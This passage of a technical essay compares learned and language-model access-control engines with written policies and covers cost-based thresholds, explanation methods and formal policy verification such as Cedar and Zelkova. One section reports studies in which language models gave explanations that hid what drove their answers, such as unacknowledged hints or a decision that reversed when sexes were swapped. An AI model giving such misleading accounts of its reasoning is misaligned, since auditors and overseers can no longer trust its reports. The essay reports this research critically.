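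Other researchers have replaced the specialised network with a language model. Zisad (2026), in *LLMAC*, started from seven written policies for a system where students submit and review homework. One allows only the author to submit a piece of work, and another allows grading only after at least two reviews. A program generated 10,000 requests, worked out the correct decision for each from the policies and added a short explanation. Zisad then used a tenth of these requests to train Mistral 7B, a fairly small language model, to give both the decision and the explanation.

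The trained model got 98.5% of decisions right, compared with 58.5% for the attribute-based policy, 27.5% for an access list controlled by the files' owners, and 14.5% for a role-based policy. These differences are weak evidence about how well written rules can work, because seven written rules determined every correct answer, and a program that applied all seven would have scored 100%.

The baselines must have been incomplete. The attribute-based policy was wrong on every grading request, even though each record includes the number of reviews and a rule could have checked that it was at least two. The role-based engine's 14.5% accuracy is even stranger, because access decisions have only two possible answers and reversing all of the engine's answers would raise its accuracy to 85.5%.

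*Agentic-ZTA* (Roy, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) compares a language-model engine with the same policies written as ordinary if-then rules, a comparison missing from *LLMAC*. The engine uses a language model in several roles, such as checking identities, certificates and threats, and combines the answers into one decision. On 160 artificial requests in a simulated military network, the engine made three false grants and five false denials, an accuracy of 95%. The rules made no errors. On one timed request, the rules took less than a millisecond and the engine took about 46 seconds. The engine took about 134 seconds on another request that needed all the checks.

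Roy and colleagues still see advantages in the slower engine, which can explain its decisions and might respond to a new kind of threat before anyone has written a rule for it. Their test could not measure how well it responds to new threats, because the written rules already covered all 160 requests. A fair test would need cases that the rules don't cover, with correct answers from people who know what the organisation wants. The Amazon data come closer to this than any of the artificial sets, but they lack resource names and reasons for the decisions.

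### Setting the threshold from costs

All the deep-learning results above use a threshold of 0.5, which makes sense only if the two errors are equally costly. Suppose the network gives a probability *p* that a request is proper. Let C_fg be the cost of a false grant and C_fd the cost of a false denial. Then:

- expected cost of granting = (1 − p) × C_fg
- expected cost of denying = p × C_fd

Granting is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_fg is less than p × C_fd, which rearranges to:

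p > C_fg ÷ (C_fg + C_fd)

If a false grant and a false denial are equally harmful, the threshold for granting access is 0.5. If a false grant is 99 times as harmful, the threshold is 0.99.

The threshold should therefore depend on the resource. Suppose a false denial at the payroll firm costs $50 in lost working time, and an improper change to the payroll records costs $4,950 on average. The engine should then grant write access only above a probability of 4,950 ÷ 5,000, or 0.99. If letting the wrong person see the canteen's supplier list costs $1, the threshold for that list is 1 ÷ 51, or about 0.02. Dana's permanent colleague, with a probability of 0.73, could see the list but not change the payroll records.

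This rule works only if the probabilities are accurate, which is difficult to check near 0.99. If they are accurate, about 10 of every 1,000 requests scored at 0.99 will be improper. Chance could easily make the number 5 or 15, and somebody would have to investigate all 1,000 requests to count them. An F1 score measured at a threshold of 0.5 doesn't show whether the probabilities are accurate, because it depends only on which side of 0.5 each one falls.

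Another way to allow for unequal costs is to change the penalty in training. Nobi tried this on the Kaggle data by giving recorded denials more weight than recorded grants. Take a group of identical requests, of which a share *p* are proper. If grants have the weight w_g and denials w_d, the penalty is lowest when the network's output is:

w_g × p ÷ (w_g × p + w_d × (1 − p))

This exceeds 0.5 only when *p* is greater than w_d ÷ (w_g + w_d), the same formula as before with weights in place of costs. Ideally, then, training with these weights and keeping the threshold at 0.5 has the same effect as raising the threshold for an ordinary network:

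| Weight of grants | Weight of denials | Equivalent threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.988 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.990 |

As Nobi weighted denials more heavily, the false grant rate fell and precision rose, but the network also refused proper requests more often and F1 declined. The weighting changed the balance between the two kinds of error but did not make the network better at telling proper requests from improper ones.

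### When improper requests are rare

The consequences of an error rate also depend on how many requests are improper. Suppose an engine receives 10,000 requests, of which 1% are improper, and it is wrong 5% of the time in each direction:

| | Requests | Granted | Denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper | 9,900 | 9,405 | 495 |
| Improper | 100 | 5 | 95 |

The engine makes 5 false grants and 495 false denials. About five out of six denials are wrong, so employees would soon start treating denials as malfunctions. If half the requests were improper, as in a balanced test set, the same engine would make 250 errors of each kind, and a much smaller share of its denials would be wrong.

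Whether the engine is worth using depends on how harmful a false grant is compared with a false denial. If a false grant is 99 times as harmful, the engine's 5 false grants and 495 false denials do as much harm as 990 false denials (5 × 99 + 495). Granting every request would do as much harm as 9,900 false denials, and so would denying every request. But if the two errors are equally harmful, granting every request is better than using the engine, because it makes only 100 errors and the engine makes 500. With these error rates, the engine is better than granting every request only if a false grant is more than about 5.2 times as harmful as a false denial.

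The mix of requests also changes what a network's probability means. For a network trained on equal numbers of grants and denials, an output of 0.5 means that the request's attributes are as typical of proper requests as of improper ones. If proper requests outnumber improper ones by 99 to 1 in an organisation, and both kinds otherwise look as they did in training, a request that scores 0.5 is 99% likely to be proper. A threshold of 0.5 then grants only requests that are at least 99% likely to be proper.

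## Explaining why a request was granted

A probability above the threshold is enough for an engine to grant a request, but it may not satisfy someone who questions the grant later. Suppose an auditor investigating an improper payment finds a change Dana made to the payroll records. The auditor may want a record of the decision to grant her access, a way to reproduce it, the reason for it, and the name of someone accountable for that reason. An engine can supply some of these without the others.

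### What rules and stored models supply

The payroll firm's written policy could have granted Dana's request under Rule 2, and its logistic regression could have granted it at a threshold of 0.25.

| | Payroll rules | Stored model with logged inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Record | log entry | log entry |
| Reproduction | rerun the old policy on the logged attributes | rerun the old model on the logged attributes |
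| Reason | Rule 2: finance, level 3 or above | probability of 0.27, above the threshold |
| Accountable person | whoever approved Rule 2 | whoever approved the model as a whole |

Either engine can easily meet the official requirements for the record. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, requires an audit record to establish what type of event occurred, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome, and who or what was involved. It does not require the reason for the decision. An optional enhancement suggests adding details such as the access-control rules that the system invoked, but a learned decision model has no rules to add.

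Accountability is harder to establish for a trained model. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which covers organisations that handle card payments, requires authorised personnel to approve privileges. Managers must also confirm at least every six months that each account's access is still appropriate, which they can't do without a list of who has access to what. The head of finance can read Rule 2 before approving it, but someone who approves a trained model has usually seen only its test results. For example, nobody at the payroll firm approved the penalty of 2 for contractors.

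To reproduce a decision, the firm needs the attributes as they were when the decision was made. If Dana has since moved to marketing, Rule 2 will deny the same request today. With a learned model, the firm must also keep the weights, the threshold and the table that converts attribute codes into inputs. The stored model will then give the same answer, although rounding differences between machines could change a decision very close to the threshold. Rerunning the model reproduces the output of 0.27 but doesn't explain how the model reached it.

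Under an explicit policy, grants are easier to explain than denials. One matching rule is a complete reason for a grant, whereas a denial usually means only that no rule matched, and many systems don't tell the user even that. *EXTree* (Chowdary and Sural, 2026) arranges the rules as a tree and searches it for the change with the lowest penalty that would turn a denial into a grant. In its example, a human-resources manager with medium clearance is denied access. The rules admit administrators, interns with medium clearance, and human-resources managers with low clearance. Changing the manager's clearance has a penalty of 70 and changing the role a penalty of 80, so the search suggests lowering the clearance. This advice is odd, and an administrator might well suspect a mistake in the rules, but it is accurate because the search uses the same policy as the access-control engine.

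### Integrated gradients

To find out which attributes mattered to their network, Nobi and colleagues used integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The method compares the actual input *x* with a baseline input *x′*, often all zeros. It moves from the baseline to the actual input in a straight line and adds up how strongly the model's output *F* responds to each attribute along the way:

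score of attribute i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The attribute scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the whole difference between the two outputs.

For Dana, a baseline of zeros represents a permanent employee outside finance and below level 3. That person's sum is −4, which gives a probability of 0.018, while Dana's sum is −1 and the probability is 0.269. Between those points the slope of the logistic curve averages 0.0837, and multiplying it by each weight gives the scores:

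| Attribute | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 3 | +0.251 |
| Level 3 or above | 2 | +0.167 |
| Contractor | −2 | −0.167 |
| Total | | 0.251 |

The total matches the difference between 0.269 and 0.018. But the scores depend on the baseline. If the baseline is a permanent employee at level 3 in another department, finance scores +0.449, contractor scores −0.299 and level scores 0, because Dana and the baseline have the same level. Both sets of scores are correct, but they compare Dana with different baselines, so an auditor needs to know which one was used. Nobi and colleagues don't say which baseline they used.

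### Scores for the access-control network

The researchers applied the method to one of their deep networks, trained on an artificial organisation with 4,500 users and no hidden attributes. They put the scores on a scale from 0 to 1, which has no negative values to mark attributes that counted against a request. The network had allowed a user called Dave to perform an operation on project D. The highest scores for that decision went to user attribute 4 and resource attribute 2. (The attributes have numbers, starting from 0, instead of names.)

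Nobi then looked at Carol, whose request for the same operation on project C the network had denied. User attribute 4 had a score of zero in that denial. Yet when Nobi gave Carol Dave's values for user attributes 1 and 4, the network granted the request. Replacing attribute 4 along with several other low-scoring attributes had no effect. The scores don't show whether attribute 1 was enough by itself or attribute 4 matters only in combination with it.

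Nobi and colleagues also ranked the attributes for the network as a whole. They calculated scores for fifty randomly chosen grants, the most their computer's memory could handle, and found that resource attribute 2 mattered most, followed by user attribute 2. To test the ranking, they replaced the attributes of 4,581 denied requests one at a time, in order of rank, with those of Dave and project D.

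After the first replacement, the network granted about 5% of the requests, and after the second about a third. The share rose to over half with further replacements, but the sixth brought it down to under 40%. At least a tenth of the requests, or more than 450, must have gone from granted back to denied after receiving another value from Dave's request, which the network had granted. Replacing all sixteen attributes would have made every request identical to Dave's, and the network would have granted them all.

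Nobi and colleagues suggest that requests with so many changes no longer resemble the data behind the network's grants. That may be right, but a perfectly sensible rule can produce the same reversal. Suppose that people at level 3 or above may read files belonging to their own department, and that the replacement values come from a finance employee at level 3 who is reading a finance file:

| Attribute replaced | User's department | User's level | File's department | Decision |
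|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | marketing | 1 | marketing | deny |
| level | marketing | 3 | marketing | grant |
| user's department | finance | 3 | marketing | deny |
| file's department | finance | 3 | finance | grant |

Working in finance can count for or against a request, depending on the file. The rules behind the artificial data included such matches between user and file, so this change in effect could mean that the network had learned them. A single score for each attribute can't represent such a match. The scores are still useful to an administrator deciding which attributes to investigate first. But they are poor reasons for a decision, because an auditor can't tell from them which other requests the network would grant.

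*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) concludes that people without access to a model, such as outside auditors, can never guarantee that its explanations are trustworthy. Each explanation applies only to a small region around one case, so it is difficult to check against other cases. The paper recommends giving third-party auditors more access to the model.

### Distilling the network into a tree

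Scores don't show how the attributes work together, so Nobi and colleagues also tried distillation, which trains a simple model to imitate a complicated one. They ran 8,772 rows through the network and recorded its probability of granting the operation for each. They then trained a decision tree on those probabilities instead of the original grants and denials. The probabilities contain more information because they distinguish a narrow grant (0.51) from a confident one (0.99).

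The researchers limited the tree to eight levels of questions, which allows up to 256 outcomes. The first question is whether resource attribute 2 is below 18. Dave's request ends at an outcome with a value of 0.82, which is a grant. The path to it gives this rule:

- user attribute 0 is between 31 and 63
- user attribute 2 is below 20
- user attribute 6 is below 50
- resource attribute 0 is below 72
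- resource attribute 2 is below 18
- resource attribute 5 is below 111

An auditor can follow this rule, but it would be hard to defend. The numbers are arbitrary codes for categories, so "below 20" could group payroll clerks with gardeners. The rule also omits user attribute 4, which had one of the two highest scores for the same decision under integrated gradients. Nobi and colleagues regard the two methods as complementary and recommend using both, but here an auditor who did so would get two different explanations for the same grant.

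The usual measure of how well a distilled tree imitates a network is fidelity:

fidelity = requests on which the tree and the network agree ÷ all requests tested

A tree that copies all of a network's decisions, including its mistakes, has a fidelity of 100% even though it isn't fully accurate. Nobi and colleagues don't report the fidelity of their tree, but they say that a tree of unlimited depth would give more precise rules, though it would also be harder to read.

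A tree with high fidelity can still omit what an auditor most needs to find. Suppose 1,000 contractors ask to change payroll records, and a network denies 980 of the requests but grants those from the 20 contractors who work at one small office. A tree that summarizes the network's decisions by denying every contractor has a fidelity of 98% on these requests. An auditor who read the tree would report that contractors can't change payroll records, even though 20 of them can.

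### Should the model be readable from the start?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects to explaining opaque models after the fact. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that an explanation that matched the original model in every case would make that model unnecessary, and that any other explanation must be wrong in some cases. For example, if a decision tree reproduced every access decision made by a neural network, a firm could load the tree into its policy engine and delete the network.

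Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate. Rudin finds that simple models often do as well as complicated ones when the data is a table whose columns have clear meanings. For example, a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use. Rudin adds that when many models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. Finding it can take a lot of computation and expert effort, which Rudin thinks is worthwhile when the stakes are high.

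The artificial organisations support this argument, since all their permissions came from written rules. Amazon's records are harder for outsiders to explain because they can't tell what the codes mean. Amazon knows what the codes mean, so it may be able to find readable rules.

A common reply is that supposedly readable models can be unreadable too. Zachary Lipton argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018) that a long list of rules or a deep tree can be less transparent than a small neural network. In their 2022 survey, Nobi and colleagues classify random forests as "white-box" models because their parts are trees. But to explain one decision by a forest of 100 trees, an auditor would have to follow 100 paths and combine the results.

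People also misread short policies. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati took written descriptions of five public policies and turned statements such as "only X may do Y" into strict prohibitions. Of the 23 prohibitions one of the researchers wrote, 16 forbade something the policy allowed. Three language models did the same task, and 63 of their 109 prohibitions were wrong. Enforcing the four sets without checking them would have blocked between 16% and 78% of what the policies granted.

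When a prohibition conflicted with the policy, the cause in 97% of cases was a different rule that granted permission. Someone at the payroll firm could make this mistake by reading Rule 2 as "only finance staff at level 3 or above may write to payroll records". That is true today but would become false if the firm added a rule for external accountants. The researchers found the errors by checking each prohibition against every possible request, which was practical because they had the complete rules.

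Lipton's objection is a good reason to keep policies small and check how people read them, but a weaker reason to prefer a network, because a misread rule still has a correct reading that someone can identify. Even in a very long policy, an auditor can establish which rule granted a request.

### Reasons from a language model

Language models can explain a decision in plain English, but the explanation may be ambiguous or inaccurate. Zisad's *LLMAC* engine gives an explanation for every decision. In one sample, it denies a request to submit homework because "Homework already submitted or user not the author," so the user can't tell which of the two grounds applied. The engine also writes its decision before its explanation, so the text of the explanation can't have influenced the decision. Zisad didn't test whether the explanations matched what the model had relied on.

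Asking a model for its reason before its decision doesn't guarantee a better reason. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says a faithful explanation must identify all the factors that made an important difference and correctly describe how they led to the decision, though it need not describe every calculation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites evidence that asking a model to explain itself can also make its predictions less accurate, so an engine that gives reasons may decide differently from one that doesn't.

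One way to test whether a model's explanations are faithful is to plant a hint in a question and check whether the model mentions it. Anthropic did this in 2025 by adding suggested answers to exam questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a hint it had used only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. Both models are now old. Barez and colleagues also note that such tests can overstate how unfaithful explanations are.

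A more recent experiment is much closer to access control. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models short profiles based on tables, such as an employee's department, salary and overtime, and asked for a yes-or-no prediction with an explanation. Other models then had to predict the first model's answer for a similar profile that differed in one or two attributes. They did this both with and without the explanation. The measure was the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

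gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 30%. Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains of 11% to 37%. They helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests models have some information about their own decisions that an outside observer lacks.

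But some explanations misled all five predicting models. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest model and 6% to 9% for the larger commercial ones. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men, and its explanation cited a preference for not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes of the people, it intervened. An auditor who accepted the first explanation would have missed that sex affected the decision.

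Better models may not give more faithful explanations. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were more faithful, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among commercial models. The first study also found that one way of prompting made explanations less faithful, even though they looked more like human reasoning. Such prompting could mislead an auditor, who will probably judge an explanation by how sensible it sounds.

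Irrelevant labels can affect explanations too. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked language models to compare two summaries and changed only the labels showing who or what had written them. The models' justifications shifted to fit the labels. The effect was much smaller when the models had to write down evidence for each criterion before scoring the summaries and couldn't edit it later. An access engine could similarly record the relevant attributes before it decides.

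Tools that read a model's internal activity don't yet give auditors a better alternative. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Three such tools did not improve its predictions over reading the transcript alone. The tools often picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never showed that one caused the other.

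The researchers found the correct answers by making each edit and rerunning the model. In one case, a model misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after they renamed two parameters. A firm that has kept its model and Dana's inputs can run the same kind of test by changing "contractor" to "permanent" and resubmitting the request.

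## Proving what a policy can never allow

Changing "contractor" to "permanent" and resubmitting Dana's request tests only one request. The payroll firm may want the much stronger assurance that no contractor can write to payroll records, whatever else is true of that person. Policy verification either proves that such a property holds for every possible request or finds a request that breaks it.

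### The payroll proof

The first step is to write the two payroll rules as formulas, with ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not":

- Rule 1: department = finance ∧ action = read ∧ resource = payroll
- Rule 2: department = finance ∧ level ≥ 3 ∧ action = write ∧ resource = payroll

The engine grants a request when Rule 1 ∨ Rule 2 is true. The property fails if the engine grants any request that fits this description:

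- Violation: status = contractor ∧ action = write ∧ resource = payroll

The question is therefore whether any request makes (Rule 1 ∨ Rule 2) ∧ Violation true. Rule 1 and Violation can't both hold, because Rule 1 requires the action to be "read" and Violation requires it to be "write". But Rule 2 places no condition on status, so a request can satisfy both Rule 2 and Violation. A program called a solver returns a counterexample, such as a request to write to a payroll record from a contractor in finance at level 3, like Dana.

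The firm repairs the policy by adding "status ≠ contractor" to Rule 2. The new condition contradicts the first part of the violation, and Rule 1 still contradicts the second, so no request can satisfy the formula. The property now holds for contractors in every department and at every level, including levels the firm has never used.

Alternatively, the firm could leave Rule 2 alone and add a rule that bars contractors from writing to payroll records and overrides every grant. This is safer if other people will add rules later, because the property holds no matter what they grant. Suppose someone writes a Rule 3 that lets external accountants correct payroll records at year-end. With just the first repair, a contractor could write to those records under Rule 3, and the firm would find out only by running the check again.

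### How an SMT solver searches

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver searches for values that make a formula true. One procedure treats each condition, such as "level ≥ 3", as simply true or false and looks for a combination that satisfies the formula. A second procedure uses the rules of arithmetic or text to check whether that combination is possible.

For instance, if the first procedure proposes "level ≥ 3" and "level < 2", the second rejects the pair. The solver records the conflict and never again tries a setting that contains it. A single conflict can eliminate millions of settings, so the solver doesn't need to check requests one by one.

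The search returns "sat" with an example of a violation, returns "unsat" if no violation exists, or runs out of time without an answer. Ordinary testing can also find a violation, but it can't show that none exists unless the tests cover every possible request.

### Margrave and the effects of a change

Researchers verified access policies before SMT solvers were common in this field. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presented Margrave, a tool for policies in the standard language XACML. Margrave turns a policy into a decision diagram, in which yes-or-no tests in a fixed order lead to a decision. The diagram leaves out tests that make no difference and stores identical parts only once.

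The paper's main example is a university where faculty assign grades and students receive them. Nobody should be able to do both for final grades. Margrave first found a problem with the request format. XACML lets one request contain two actions, so a student could ask to receive a grade and assign it at the same time, and the whole request would be approved because one of the actions was permitted. With each request limited to one action, Margrave then found a person who was both a student and a faculty member. Excluding that case solved the problem until the policy let relatives of faculty take courses, because a professor's spouse can also be a professor.

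These checks work only for properties that someone has thought of. Margrave also offers change-impact analysis, which compares two versions of a policy and lists the requests that get different decisions. In one version, the researchers deliberately gave teaching assistants the same rights as faculty. The comparison listed eight changes, four of which involved final grades. An administrator who had meant assistants to handle only internal grades would see the mistake without having stated any property. For the repaired Rule 2, the list should contain only write requests from finance contractors at level 3 or above.

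Fisler and colleagues also tested Margrave on the policy of a working program for managing academic conferences. The policy had 50 yes-or-no variables, which allow about 1.1 quadrillion combinations, but its diagram had only 1,268 nodes. Loading the policy took about two seconds. Checking each of twelve properties took less than a millisecond, and comparing two versions of the policy took two milliseconds. The checks found some violations that came from how the researchers had modelled the policy and others that looked like real bugs.

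Margrave covered only part of XACML. It needed a separate variable for every attribute value in the policy and didn't support complex conditions, so "level 3 or above" would have to be written as a list of levels.

### Zelkova and Amazon's cloud

Policies in Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, are harder to analyse because they contain text patterns, ranges of internet addresses and dates. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, which translates these policies into formulas for SMT solvers. Some customers had tried listing every possible request instead, but quickly found this impractical.

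Zelkova's basic operation is to check whether one policy allows anything that another does not. For policies A and B, it looks for a request that satisfies A ∧ ¬B. Customers can write a property as a policy that sets an upper limit on what anyone should be able to do, so they don't have to learn a separate language for properties.

In the researchers' example, policy A lets students read an exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Policy B lets everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students can't read the answers. B allows everything that A allows, but it also opens the folder to anyone on the internet. A stranger can read even the answers, because the exception applies only to students.

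Wildcards in the text patterns make this problem PSPACE-complete, which in theory puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. In practice, Backes and colleagues found that Zelkova could answer 99% of questions in under 160 milliseconds, and AWS was already running it many millions of times a day. A more recent Amazon article, *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers*, reports that one solver, cvc5, handles about a billion calls a day across several products, including tools for analysing access policies.

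At this volume, even rare solver timeouts matter. When the solver times out, a service that blocks public access to files has no proof that the policy is private. The cautious response is to treat the policy as public and block it, but this can lock out the intended users even though nobody has changed anything.

### Cedar's machine-checked translation

AWS later designed a policy language, Cedar, with analysis in mind from the start. A Cedar version of Rule 2, with the overriding prohibition, might be:

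```
permit (principal, action == Action::"write",
        resource in Folder::"payroll")
when { principal.department == "finance" && principal.level >= 3 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"write",
        resource in Folder::"payroll")
when { principal.status == "contractor" };
```

The engine grants a request if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy language designed without features, such as general loops, that would make policies hard to analyse. As a result, the translation into formulas is sound, so a reported proof is correct for every request, and complete, so a reported violation can happen. It is also decidable, which means an algorithm can always reach an answer, though not necessarily quickly. Questions about the paper's example policies took 75 milliseconds on average to translate and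 solve.

Cedar's handling of errors could undermine the payroll prohibition. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), the engine ignores any rule that causes an error. If Dana's record had no "status" attribute, the forbid rule would fail and the permit rule would still grant the request. Cedar has a validator to prevent this. It compares the rules with a declared list of attributes and, if status is optional, rejects any rule that uses it without first checking that it is present.

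The translation can also have bugs, which could make a false proof look valid. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) addresses this by proving the translation correct in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. The proofs revealed several subtle errors during development. They also cover the step that turns a solver's answer into a concrete request, which is needed because a solver may return something impossible, such as a folder that contains itself. The solver is the main part that users must still trust without such a proof.

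Torlak used this framework to verify five analyses from an AWS service in one working day. A demonstration tool built on these analyses took less than 20 milliseconds to generate each query and less than 40 to solve it. It found possible mistakes in three of eight example applications.

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, the 2025 announcement of an open-source version of the tools, shows how an overriding prohibition can go wrong. A photo-sharing policy lets owners see their own photos and lets everyone see public ones. A developer splits it into shorter rules and adds one that forbids access to private photos. The comparison tool shows that the new version, though it looks equivalent, allows less, because owners can no longer open their own private photos. The payroll firm should run the same comparison before adding its prohibition on contractors.

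Cedar now also controls what some AI agents can do. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (AWS, March 2026) announces a service that checks each agent's request to use a tool against Cedar policies. Customers can describe a rule in English and have software draft the policy. According to AWS, automated reasoning then checks whether the draft is too permissive, is too restrictive, or contains conditions no request could meet.

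### What a proof takes for granted

The payroll proof is about the attribute "contractor", so it covers a contractor only if the firm's records list them as one. If someone in human resources enters Dana as permanent by mistake, the engine will let her write and the proof will still be valid.

The property being proved must also be the right one. AWS offers a check for whether a policy allows public access. *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) explains that one test is whether the policy admits more than a set number of internet addresses. A policy that admits slightly fewer than that number can pass the test and still let in many strangers.

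A proof about a policy also assumes that the engine applies the policy correctly. AWS replaced its authorisation engine, which makes trillions of decisions a day, with a formally verified one. Rungta (2024) reports that the company ran more than a quadrillion tests to make sure the change wouldn't affect customers.

The payroll proof is also limited to fixed rules. It doesn't establish that Dana will never be able to write to payroll records, because a manager could make her permanent tomorrow. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied the broader question of whether a subject could ever gain a particular right as permissions change. They represented permissions as a table with a row for each subject, a column for each object and a list of rights in each cell. Commands can change the table, for example by letting a file's owner give someone else the right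 to read it, or by creating new subjects and files.

They used the name "safety problem" for the question of whether a subject can ever acquire a particular right, and proved that no algorithm can solve it for every system of this kind. The table can serve as a computer's memory and the commands as its program, arranged so that someone gains the right if and only if the program stops. An algorithm that solved the safety problem could therefore determine whether any program will stop, which no algorithm can do.

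The result depends on commands being very general. With a fixed set of people and files, the table has a finite number of possible states, and a program could in principle explore them all. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* describes another system, published by Jones, Lipton and Snyder in 1976, in which the question can be settled in time proportional to the system's size. *Specifying and Reasoning about Dynamic Access-Control Policies* (Dougherty, Fisler and Krishnamurthi, 2006) identifies useful questions about changing environments that an algorithm can always answer. A firm that wants guarantees about future access should therefore restrict how people can grant permissions.

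### Using a classifier to check rules

*Machine Learning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Hu, 2021), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes checking a policy by applying a classification algorithm to its rules. According to NIST's *Access Control Policy Tool*, this method is meant to avoid writing exhaustive test cases or translating the policy into another system, which can be impractical if the policy has complicated logic or many rules.

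A classifier can reveal some faults in a policy. If one rule grants a request and another denies a request with identical attributes, no classifier can match both, so accuracy below 100% is a sign of a conflict. But high accuracy is not a proof, because a classifier generalises from the cases it receives and may be wrong about a combination that none of them covers. Cedar's tools translate policies for solvers automatically, so the difficulty of translation is now a weaker reason to avoid them, at least for policies written in Cedar.

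### Proofs about simple learned models

Some learned decision models are easy to verify. In the payroll firm's logistic regression, the highest score a contractor can get is Dana's, −4 + 3 + 2 − 2 = −1. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a score of 0, so this sum proves that the model denies every contractor. At a threshold of 0.25, which corresponds to a score of about −1.1, the model allows Dana, so the property no longer holds.

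With the higher threshold, the learned model has a property that the original Rule 2 lacked. But nobody put it there deliberately, and retraining could remove it. If the weight for contractors changed from −2 to −0.9, Dana's score would be +0.1 and the model would let her write.

A single decision tree is almost as easy, since a program can check each path that ends in a grant. Random forests and gradient boosting are harder because they add up the outputs of many trees. Suppose a model has two trees and grants write access when their sum is above 0:

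| Tree 1 | Value | Tree 2 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| not in finance | −3 | permanent | +1 |
| finance, below level 3 | −1 | contractor, main office | −3 |
| finance, level 3 or above | +2 | contractor, small office | +1 |

A program encodes this model by requiring that exactly one outcome applies in each tree, that the conditions on that outcome's path hold, and that the sum is above 0. It then adds the condition that the person is a contractor. A solver finds one solution, a contractor at the small office who works in finance at level 3 or above. A simplified explanation of the model could easily omit this exception, but a solver that completes the search will find it.

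Two trees with three outcomes each have nine combinations of outcomes, while a hundred trees with eight outcomes each have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of these combinations are impossible because they would require, for example, a person to be both a permanent employee and a contractor. A solver can skip those in bulk, but no known method is fast for every model.

Verifying tree models can be hard because they can encode a notoriously hard puzzle called 3-SAT. Solving the puzzle means finding out whether some choice of true and false meets every demand in a list, where each demand looks like "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". A small tree can output 1 when one demand is met and 0 when it isn't. With 200 demands, the trees' outputs can add up to 200 only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every tree model would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and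 no known algorithm does that.

### Neural networks

Many neural networks consist of units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. A solver can encode a unit with input x and output y as a choice between two cases:

(x ≥ 0 ∧ y = x) ∨ (x < 0 ∧ y = 0)

Once the solver has chosen a case for every unit, the network reduces to linear arithmetic. But 300 units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, as many as the hundred trees have.

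Modern verifiers avoid most of these combinations by calculating bounds. Consider a tiny network for write requests, in which F, L and C are each 1 or 0 for finance, level 3 or above, and contractor:

- h = max(0, F + L − C − 1)
- score = 4h − 2, with a grant if the score is above 0

For a contractor, C is 1, so the sum inside the brackets is F + L − 2, which lies between −2 and 0. The unit's output is therefore always 0 and the score is always −2, which proves that the network denies every contractor. A permanent finance employee at level 3 gets a score of +2 and can write. In larger networks, the bounds are often too loose to settle the question. The verifier then splits the problem into cases, for example one where a unit's output is 0 and one where it is positive, and calculates tighter bounds for each case.

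Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best tools now work in roughly this way. One of the competition's tests consists of 3-SAT puzzles encoded as ReLU networks, so the argument about worst cases also applies to neural networks. This worst-case difficulty doesn't settle whether networks are harder to verify than policies in practice, because Zelkova's problem is at least as hard in theory, yet solving it usually takes a fraction of a second.

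The sizes in the competition can be misleading unless one also considers what each test asks:

| Test | Parameters | Inputs | Cases each question covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16, image recognition | 138 million | about 150,000 | small changes to one image |
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | a range of flight situations |
| SAT ReLU, encoded puzzles | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | every combination of true and false |
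| Cersyve, safety of control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | every state within set limits |

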